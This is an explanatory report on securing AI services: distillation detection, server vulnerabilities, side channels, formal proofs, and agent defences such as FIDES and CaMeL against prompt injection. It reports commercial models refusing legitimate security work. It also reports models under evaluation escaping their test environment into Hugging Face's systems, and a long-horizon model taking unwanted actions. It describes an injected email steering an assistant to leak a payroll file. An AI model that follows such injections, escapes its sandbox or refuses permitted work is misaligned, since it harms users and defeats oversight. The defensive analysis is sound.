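To find such patterns, a provider has to analyse many customers' requests together, which Carlini and colleagues warn can create serious privacy risks. Large businesses and people running benchmarks also send thousands of similar prompts, so the detectors will sometimes flag them. If a provider had 50 million honest accounts and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would flag 50,000 accounts, twice as many as Alibaba's operators allegedly used. Anthropic doesn't say how often its detectors make this mistake.

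Distillers can also spread their requests across several providers, so the US agencies want AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they detect. SecureWorld points out that the agencies didn't specify who should organise this or what legal protection the participants would have. A customer wrongly flagged by one provider could also have trouble with the others as a result of the sharing.

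After detecting a suspect, a provider can ban the account or quietly make its answers less useful for training. Google says it has real-time defences that can degrade the distiller's model. The agencies recommend subtle changes to the answers, such as less detailed reasoning, without telling the suspect, who could switch accounts if warned. They would tell legitimate safety researchers about the changes, but the provider first has to recognise those researchers. A wrongly suspected customer might pay for worse answers and never find out, while a banned customer would know and could complain. Secretly degrading answers therefore seems the hardest of the defences to justify without strong evidence against the account.

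Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is especially useful for training because it shows a method as well as a result. Google therefore usually shows users only a summary. This makes it harder for honest users to find where an answer went wrong and for researchers to study the model. Hiding the full reasoning also gives incomplete protection. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported a flaw affecting OpenAI's protection of reasoning traces that could have made distillation cheaper.

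### How much ability does an imitation gain?

Measuring how much distillation helps requires training the same model with and without the other company's answers and comparing the results. For the models in this dispute, only the accused companies can do that. Anthropic's account includes no such comparison. The agencies write that distillation makes development much faster and cheaper, but their summary gives no figure for the savings.

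The performance of the accused companies' models is weak evidence of distillation. According to CyberScoop, Moonshot said that Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but performed at a frontier level. Either distillation or good engineering might explain this. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some to the model's technical innovations.

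If the reported exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected about 13 billion tokens from Claude, and DeepSeek about 150 million. The largest model in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues trained on about 260 billion tokens, and commercial models train on far more, so the answers couldn't replace pre-training. They could still matter a great deal in later stages, where developers use much smaller datasets to teach skills such as coding. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work is plausible for some skills but looks overstated for whole models. Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, so the true volumes may be higher.

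Chan reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies can never get ahead by distilling American models. That is probably true of a company that only imitates a model's answers. But a company can also use another model's tasks and grades to train its own by trial and error, which may not limit its model in the same way.

### Lost safeguards and commercial interests

Anthropic's main safety argument against distillation is that an imitation is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This makes sense because a distiller collects useful answers and has little reason to collect refusals, and the filters around the original model don't carry over. A distiller can also choose which restrictions to teach. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

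But Anthropic reports no tests of whether distilled models are less safe than others, and a company that distills a model can add its own safeguards. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can remove those safeguards, whether or not the model was distilled. According to Ruberry, Anthropic has also warned that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos at hacking. If it does, it could be dangerous wherever its abilities came from. Distillation matters to safety mainly if it lets such models appear sooner or lets less capable companies build them.

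The companies making the accusations also have money at stake. Osmonbekov (2026) connected Anthropic's dispute with Alibaba to doubts about whether Anthropic's lead is secure enough for a stock-market listing, and noted that US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. Anthropic has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that Chinese progress doesn't show the limits have failed, because much of it came from distillation, which also requires advanced chips. That argument depends on how much of the progress came from distillation, which nobody has measured, and accepting it would lead to policies that help Anthropic against its competitors.

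Although the developers making these accusations have a commercial motive, several have independently described similar campaigns, and the evidence that Chinese companies collected answers in bulk against the providers' terms is fairly strong. The evidence that these companies' models owe most of their ability to those answers is much weaker, so a government deciding whether to impose sanctions or further export controls should treat the two claims separately.

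## How can the servers that run a model be attacked?

People who distil a model use its servers normally, but other attackers target the servers themselves. They exploit flaws in the software or measure information it unintentionally leaks through side channels. Operators can fix most known flaws with an update, but side channels are harder to close because they come from the same techniques that make inference fast and cheap.

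### The path of one request

Suppose a user types "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" into a chatbot. The browser encrypts the question with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, and sends it to the provider's gateway. The gateway checks the user's account, counts the request against any limits and forwards it to a server. The gateway should be the only machine that outsiders can reach, because the software behind it often accepts any request it receives.

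A scheduler decides when each request runs. It has to divide scarce chip memory among the waiting requests, and it should stop one customer from taking so much that the others have to wait.

The request then reaches the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and runs the model. The engine converts the question into tokens and decodes any attached image or video. It should treat all of this input as data and never execute it as commands.

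To produce one token, a chip has to read most or all of the model's weights from its memory. It can then use those weights for dozens of requests in little extra time, so the engine runs many requests together in a batch. Different users' conversations therefore go through the same computation, and the engine must keep them separate and return each answer to the right person.

As the model reads the question, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token. Processing each later token requires these lists again, so the engine saves them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte, and a conversation of 2,000 tokens takes about a gigabyte. Newer designs use less memory per token, but their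 users send much longer prompts. One customer's request should not be able to read another customer's part of the cache.

Finally, the engine streams the answer, sending tokens as the model produces them so the user can start reading right away. TLS protects the question and the answer only while they travel over the network. The provider's servers handle both as plain text, unless the model runs in a trusted execution environment.

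### Flaws in inference servers

The worst flaws let an outsider run commands on the server. vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine, had one from version 0.8.3 until its developers fixed it in 0.14.1, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, published in February 2026. The flaw combined an error message that revealed a memory address with a video-decoding library that could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses to make such writes hard to exploit, but the leaked address cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

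OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) rates the vLLM flaw 9.8 out of 10 on the industry's usual severity scale. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical because an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by a user. vLLM doesn't require a login by default, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) warns that the attack was possible even when operators had turned on access keys.

Triton, NVIDIA's software for running many kinds of models, had a similar combination of flaws. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by Wiz, the security company that found the flaws, describes an error message that revealed the internal name of a block of memory. Another feature let customers' programs share memory with the server but didn't check that the memory belonged to the customer. An attacker without an account could have combined the two to take over the server, steal its models, read users' data and change the models'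 answers. NPAV's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server vulnerabilities overview* gives two of the three flaws severity scores of 8.1 and 7.5. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07, released on August 4, 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported them.

Both cases began with an error message that contained too much detail. Operators can easily avoid this by sending outsiders a generic message with a reference number and keeping the details in an internal log. The main drawback is that honest programmers will find it harder to work out why a request failed.

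Other flaws expose data without giving an attacker control. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, had a flaw called Bleeding Llama, with a severity of 9.1. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), versions before 0.17.1 could read past the end of the intended memory while loading weights from a GGUF file. Avoiding formats that can run code would not have prevented this, because the bug was in the program that reads the file.

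GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reproduces a summary by Cyera, the security company that discovered the flaw. The exposed memory held users' messages, system prompts and environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys. Cyera estimated that the flaw could affect 300,000 servers. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes this as the number reachable from the internet, so it may include servers whose owners had already updated. NewMaxx dates the fix to February 25 and the public disclosure to May 5, so owners had little reason to hurry during the almost ten weeks they had to update before the details came out.

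Installing updates promptly would have protected Ollama's users, but Triton's users had no update to install during those 81 days. A gateway with a login would have stopped strangers in the meantime, but not necessarily customers, because a gateway that forwards videos may also forward a malicious one. Operators therefore have good reason to run the engine without administrator rights and to restrict which other machines it can contact, so that an intruder who takes over the engine can't easily take control of the whole machine or reach others.

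### Keeping tenants apart

When customers run programs on a shared machine, the cloud company usually puts each program in a container, a package that holds the program and the files it needs. Containers share the machine's operating system, which is supposed to keep them apart. Virtual machines provide stronger separation because each has its own operating system, and a smaller layer of software beneath them divides up the hardware.

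NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to its chips. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed that a malicious container could use a configuration error in the toolkit to gain full control of the host machine. The flaw had a severity of 9.0 out of 10, and Wiz exploited it with three lines of code. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker could have read or altered the data and models of every other customer on that machine. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on large groups of machines.

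Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable. SC Media reports that the estimate came from an analysis of more than 100,000 environments. According to SecurityWeek, the biggest risk was to services that let customers run their own containers on shared chips. A company that ran only its own containers was much safer, because an attacker first had to get a malicious container into its system. The 37% figure therefore probably overstates how many environments a stranger could have broken into.

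This was the second escape from NVIDIA containers that Wiz had disclosed in about a year, so a cloud company shouldn't rely on containers alone to separate customers who don't trust each other. It can give each customer a virtual machine, or a whole physical machine with its own chips. A dedicated machine also prevents most spying by other tenants through shared hardware, including reading data left in a chip's memory. But a customer who keeps a dedicated chip busy only a tenth of the time pays about ten times as much per answer as one who shares a chip that is always busy.

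Customers who only send prompts to a shared model can't run their own containers, so they have fewer ways to attack each other. The serving engine itself must keep them separate, and some optimizations that reduce its computation weaken that separation.

### What a shared cache reveals

When two prompts begin with the same text, the keys and values for that text are identical, so an engine can compute them once and reuse them. This is called prefix caching. Some services also use semantic caching, which stores a finished answer and returns it when someone asks a similar question. Both make the reply noticeably faster.

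That difference in speed is a side channel. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) summarises an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who showed that someone using the same server could guess at other users' prompts and time the replies. A fast reply suggests that another user has recently sent the same text or something close to it. With prefix caching, a guess has to match from the first word, so the method should work best on predictable prompts, such as a company's standard form with only a name or diagnosis to fill in, and long, unusual messages would be much harder to guess.

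The most direct defence is to give each customer a separate cache. People within one company can still benefit from each other's requests, but the engine has to repeat work for different companies. Suppose 1,000 companies use a chatbot with the same 2,000-token system prompt. With the LLaMA model above, one shared copy of that prompt's keys and values would take up about a gigabyte, while separate copies for all the companies at once would take up about 1,000 gigabytes.

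A compromise is to share only text that the provider wrote and doesn't need to keep secret, such as that system prompt, and to keep everything a customer adds in a private cache. A fast reply then reveals nothing about another customer's words, and much of the saving remains if the shared text is long. Random delays are a weaker solution because they slow everyone down and an attacker may be able to average them out by repeating the measurement.

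### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone can also learn about a conversation from outside the server, without sending any requests. TLS hides the content of a message but not its length. The encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant, or

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C.

If a service sends each token separately, an observer can work out how many characters each token has. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct answers, and Microsoft (2025) reports that they succeeded in many cases. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, responded by adding a random amount of padding to each streamed token.

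Token timing can also reveal information. In speculative decoding, a cheaper method guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, so predictable text arrives faster. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a paper that used this kind of leak to extract text from a confidential data store at more than 25 tokens a second.

McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tried to identify only the topic of a conversation. They assumed an attacker who can record encrypted traffic but can't decrypt it, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. They had an LLM generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercially available models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They made each prompt unique by adding extra spaces, so that caching wouldn't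 distort the results.

The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money-laundering questions from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages. They held back 20 of the 100 wordings for testing, so the classifiers couldn't succeed just by memorising the traffic from particular questions.

Their main measure combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and random guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The paper's text gives this figure as above 98%, but four of the 17 fall short of that in its results table. Scores were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

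Almost half the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, whereas very few real ones are. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how the attack would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. They projected that, for 17 models, an attacker could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The test was too small to establish this. The reported percentages imply that it included only about 2,300 unrelated questions per model. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated question in 2,300 would have more than a one-in-three chance of flagging none in such a test. In the projected traffic, it would produce about 22 false alarms for every conversation it correctly identified. McDonald and Bar Or also call for a conservative interpretation.

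The study also covered only one topic and single questions. Real traffic is more varied and noisier, which would make the attack harder. But accuracy improved with more training data, and an attacker who watched the same person for months might combine many weak signals. The experiment is strong evidence that encrypted traffic reveals something about the topic, but weaker evidence that a government could use it to pick out individuals from millions of users.

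The table shows the defences that McDonald and Bar Or tested on GPT-4o mini, a model that was unusually resistant to them.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random padding to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small bursts |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times as much traffic |

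Sending tokens in groups worked better for most of the other models tested, and groups of five removed most of the risk. At 50 tokens a second, groups of five would still arrive ten times a second, so few readers would notice the delay. But this defence isn't reliable either. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about four tokens at a time, and the classifier still found a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm. Sending the whole answer at once would hide the sequence of sizes, but the user would wait ten seconds for a 500-token answer at that speed, and an observer could still see its total length.

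McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft used random padding similar to Cloudflare's.

Padding does not remove the leak. The classifier scored the 92.9% in the table on a Microsoft-hosted model with padding turned on, probably because timing and total length still gave it useful information. McDonald and Bar Or judged that the remaining leak was probably no longer practical to exploit with current methods, though better methods could change this. The results for Claude 3 Haiku give their view some support. The classifier scored a similar 91.2% on that model without any padding, yet when it was set to find a tenth of the money laundering conversations in the projected traffic, only 2.3% of the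 conversations it flagged would have been about money laundering.

### Requests designed to be expensive

An attacker can also make a service slow or unavailable without breaking into it. Most page views on an ordinary website take about as much computation as each other, but one request to an LLM can take thousands of times as much as another. Even a short question may lead a model to write many pages of reasoning before it answers.

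Long prompts use memory as well as time. An 80-gigabyte chip running the LLaMA model above has about 66 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for roughly 60 conversations of 2,000 tokens. If a similar model accepted a 100,000-token prompt, it would use as much memory for that prompt as for 50 of those conversations.

Providers therefore need to limit tokens as well as requests. They can cap the length of each prompt and answer, the total tokens an account uses per minute, and the number of requests it runs at once. The scheduler can also give each customer a fair share of the chip, so that someone who sends a hundred huge requests mostly delays their own. These limits take very little computation to enforce, but they hinder honest customers who need to analyse long documents or run many agents at once.

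A provider could instead add more servers whenever demand rises. This keeps the service available, but an attacker can then run up a very large bill for the provider, or for a customer whose access key they have stolen. A spending limit for each account prevents this, but an attacker with a stolen key can then use up the budget and cut off the customer's service.

### Stored prompts and logs

Providers may store prompts and answers long after a conversation ends so that they can show users their past conversations, investigate faults and detect abuse. An attacker who breaks into these logs may obtain far more than one who reads a server's memory, because logs can cover months of conversations instead of only those in progress. Even logs without names can be sensitive, because people paste passwords, medical details and unpublished code into chatbots.

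The surest way for a provider to protect stored conversations is to keep less data. It can delete conversations after a fixed period, remove anything that looks like a password before storing them, and record only token counts where that is enough for billing. It can encrypt the remaining data with a different key for each customer, limit who can read it, and log every time an employee does. The provider also needs to account for copies, since a deleted conversation may remain in a backup or an error-tracking tool.

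Storing less user data makes some attacks harder to detect. Providers find distillation campaigns by comparing requests from many accounts, and they can't do that with conversations they have deleted. Keeping a summary of each request after deleting its full text is a reasonable compromise, but investigators would then have less evidence to clear a wrongly suspected customer.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

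Developers could avoid some emergency updates if they could show before release that their software had no memory errors. They usually look for such errors by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. Fuzzing can't try every input, since there are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes.

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every possible input. It used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

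The researchers started with existing tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. They turned each test into a precise statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). They compiled the test programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, and Claude wrote proofs about the resulting machine code. A program called Rocq then checked every step, so users need to trust only Rocq's small checking program, the statement and the mathematical model of the computer, not Claude's reasoning.

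OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and total about 180 million lines. Nobody could review that much by hand, so the automatic checker is essential. OpenNET also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change a library before it could prove the statement, the proof applies to the corrected version, and people using the old one don't benefit from it until they update.

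The conditions exclude much of what an inference server does. Each test program ran a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and had all its code in one file. According to OpenNET, the proofs don't cover multithreading problems, libraries loaded while a program is running, or hardware that works incorrectly. An inference server uses many threads and often several machines, and does most of its arithmetic on accelerators. A proof about one image library would help such a server, but wouldn't make the whole server safe.

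Most data centres use x86 processors rather than RISC-V ones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof of its kind to cover a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. The x86 instruction set is harder to model, so this is an important step towards verifying the software that data centres run. Like the RISC-V proofs, it covers the machine code itself, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

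A correct proof can also prove the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. They work for Runtime Verification, a company in the field, but the flaws described above support their argument.

| Problem | Would a proof of no crashes or memory errors rule it out? |
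|---|---|
| vLLM's video decoder writes past the end of its memory | Yes, if the proof covers the decoder |
| Ollama reads past the end of its memory | Yes, if the proof covers the file loader |
| An error message in vLLM or Triton reveals internal details | No, because the program doesn't crash |
| Triton doesn't check who owns a block of memory | No, because the missing check is an error in the rules for access |
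| NVIDIA's toolkit has an unsafe configuration | No, because the fault is in the settings |
| Reply times or message sizes reveal a conversation | No, because the proof doesn't cover timing or message size |

A logic bug is an error in a program's rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs break unwritten rules about how software should behave and rarely cause the failures that automatic tools can detect. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of finding these bugs with LLMs, and the simplest worked best.

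To prove that a program has no logic bugs, someone first has to write down the rules it should follow. OpenNET describes two examples from the October project. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter followed a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the interpreter against real Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

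Compression formats and programming languages are unusually well suited to this kind of proof because they have detailed public definitions. Inference servers have no equivalent definition of which customer may read which memory, or of how much the timing of a reply is allowed to reveal. Their developers would have to write one before Claude or anyone else could prove that a server isolates its customers from one another.

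## What limits the damage when a model with tools is misled or misbehaves?

Even a server with no bugs will carry out a harmful action if the model requests it through a tool the model is allowed to use. Developers can train models to resist bad instructions, but limits are more dependable when ordinary software outside the model controls what it can read, change and send. This software can rule out some kinds of harm, though the strictest designs also stop the model from finishing some legitimate work.

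### How an email becomes an action

Suppose Maya has an assistant that can read her email, open her files and send them to people. She asks it to summarise her latest emails and send the summary to her manager. One email, from a stranger, includes a line telling the assistant to send the company's payroll file to an outside address.

The assistant runs in a loop. A program gives the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Once the assistant has fetched the emails, the conversation contains both Maya's request and the stranger's line. As *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) explains, both arrive through the same text channel, and models can't reliably tell instructions from data.

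If the assistant could only write summaries, this prompt injection might spoil one of them. Because it can also send files, the same injection could expose everyone's salary.

Newer models resist such attacks much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents built from each of five models on 949 combinations of a task and a planted instruction. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. But these attacks came from a fixed list, and the paper notes that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

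Filters also help, but not enough. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, cleaning every message that entered or left an agent cut the success rate of injections from 43% to 9.5%. If each attempt independently had a 9.5% chance of success, a stranger who sent Maya ten emails containing injections would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Restricting what the assistant can do

The first protection is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. Maya's assistant needs her inbox and perhaps one project folder. If it can't open the payroll file, no email can make it send that file, though it could still send something from the project folder. The security company Rapid7 similarly recommends keeping broad cloud credentials away from programs that process datasets and separating those programs from other systems.

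Short-lived credentials limit how long stolen access is useful. For example, the assistant might get a key that opens the project folder for ten minutes. The assistant could still send a file during that time, but someone who found the key in a log the next day couldn't use it.

A sandbox helps when the assistant runs code, for example to convert a spreadsheet attached to an email. If the attachment contains malware, the sandbox should keep it away from Maya's other files and passwords. The sandbox doesn't restrict the email tool, which needs outside access to work.

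A list of approved destinations would block the stranger's request directly. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gateway that checks every tool call before it runs. One rule allows a recipient only if the user named them or they are in the organisation's directory. The stranger's address meets neither condition, so the gateway refuses the call and returns the reason to the assistant. A second rule allows risky actions, such as deleting a file or changing a password, only if the user's request contains a matching word. Neither rule would stop the assistant from sending the payroll file to a colleague who shouldn't see it. The egress limits that protect model weights wouldn't stop this either, because the file is so small.

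The gateway's evaluation replayed recorded tool calls and counted an attack as blocked if the gateway refused at least one of them. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might reach the same goal through a different sequence of calls.

Human approval covers cases that fixed rules miss. Before sending anything, the assistant could show Maya the file name and the recipient. She would probably notice an unfamiliar address the first time, but after approving fifty harmless requests she might stop reading them. The approval message also has to come from the program rather than the model, because an injected instruction could make the model describe the payroll file as a meeting agenda.

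### FIDES: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

These protections all restrict the assistant after the stranger's words have reached the model that makes the decisions. Another approach is to keep those words from reaching the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this by labelling data.

Every piece of data gets two labels, one recording whether it comes from a trusted source and the other listing who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is subject to the restrictions on all of them. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted. If Maya, Ben and Chloe may read the first document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read the second, only Ben and Chloe may read the summary.

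A simple agent could use these labels by tracking the whole conversation. Once the model had read a stranger's email, the conversation would become untrusted, and the program would block every consequential action from then on. This is secure, but Maya's assistant could never read her email and then send a summary. FIDES makes this possible by hiding the untrusted text:

1. Maya's request is trusted, so the main model, called the planner, reads it and asks for her emails.
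2. The program stores the untrusted parts of the emails in variables. The planner sees only the variables' names.
3. The planner asks a second model to summarise the contents. This model has no tools, and its summary goes into another variable, also with an untrusted label.
4. The planner asks to send that variable to Maya's manager.
5. Before sending it, the program checks the labels. It can require that only trusted text influenced the choice of tool and recipient, that the manager may read everything behind the summary, or both.

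The stranger's line reaches only the second model, which can't send anything. The line could still make the summary wrong or empty, which might misinform Maya's manager, but the payroll file stays where it is.

Some tasks require the planner to know what an email contains. If Maya says "add a meeting to my calendar if anyone asks for one", the planner has to learn whether anyone asked. FIDES can restrict the second model's reply to yes or no, so the reply can't carry an instruction. A stranger could still cause a false yes or influence the details of the meeting.

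Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two versions of the company's data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls that the agent made. Writing ≈ for "identical in everything public", the property is:

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

Changing the secrets can't change what those calls write in public places. An observer might still learn something from which calls the agent made, or from their timing or size. The proof also depends on the labels being correct.

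The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with planted instructions in some of the data. Using GPT-4o, an unprotected agent allowed 152 attacks to succeed. FIDES allowed 21 with its label checks turned off, because the planner could then open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With the checks on, no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes, which the researchers dismissed after inspecting them. They discounted some such cases because the policy allowed the action.

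The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels on the whole conversation | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In these results, the average score across the four environments falls from 84% to 50%, though Costa and colleagues call the loss modest. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables more skilfully and raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Better models can't remove the whole loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

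### Fewer interruptions, screens and teams

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison is unfair to FIDES. Companies rarely let an unprotected agent act freely, and many products ask a person to approve each consequential action. A system with labels needs approval only when an action fails the check. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent without labels needed a total of about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 at a similar completion rate.

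PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by telling the planner the rules so that it can look for a plan that complies. With o4-mini, it needed about 19 approvals, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7%. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If a colleague emails Maya a list of ten jobs, she can read and endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if she misses a malicious line, the labels no longer protect her. The experiments counted how often the system interrupted users, but assumed that users would approve and refuse correctly.

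Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the two models more strictly. The planner writes a complete program from the user's request before any outside text arrives, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add steps. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

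Planning everything in advance is much harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write instructions for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on a benchmark of computer tasks.

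It also had a weakness called branch steering. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice could lead the agent to an attacker's website through a step the plan already allows. A rule about emails can specify who may receive them, but a rule about clicks is much harder to write because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion, and they designed attacks to get around each check. For now, an agent with access to sensitive accounts is easier to secure if it uses specific tools such as "send email" instead of a mouse.

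CaMeL can fail when agents work in a team, even if it protects each one. Suppose one agent reads Maya's email, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. The coordinator puts the email summary into its request to the sender. The sender trusts the whole request because it came from the coordinator, so it treats the stranger's line in the summary as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure with GPT-5.2. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any such team with access to an untrusted source is vulnerable for some user requests, even if every member is secure individually.

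Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the tests above, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, protecting each agent individually lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than another point. The loss in task completion from a guarantee therefore seems to be shrinking, but ordinary attacks on unprotected models are also succeeding less often. A company might reasonably skip the guarantee for an assistant that only drafts replies. If the assistant can make payments or open the payroll file, a good score against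 a fixed list of attacks offers little reassurance, because a real attacker can keep trying new ones.

### When the model itself is the problem

FIDES, PRUDENTIA and CaMeL all assume that the planner is trustworthy. If it misunderstands Maya and sends her manager the wrong file, or does something nobody asked for, the action may not break any of the label rules. Least privilege, sandboxes and approved destinations still help in these cases, because they limit what the model can do regardless of the cause.

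Some failures appear only over a long series of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model took kinds of unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. After further alignment work, it restored limited access with new tests, more ways for users to see and control what the model was doing, and monitoring of the whole sequence of actions, which can be harmful even when each step looks harmless.

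In July 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The incident showed that the boundary a developer has to secure includes shared services and credentials. If the sandbox that converts Maya's spreadsheets can reach a service used by the whole company, that service and any passwords it holds are part of the sandbox's boundary and need to be protected as carefully as the sandbox itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new controls meant to ensure that a break-in at one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

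### Preparing to respond

Hugging Face's responders had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The responders then ran Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company.

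*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found the same problem in 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests containing security terms, because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. Providers face a dilemma, since an attacker can also claim to be investigating an incident. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

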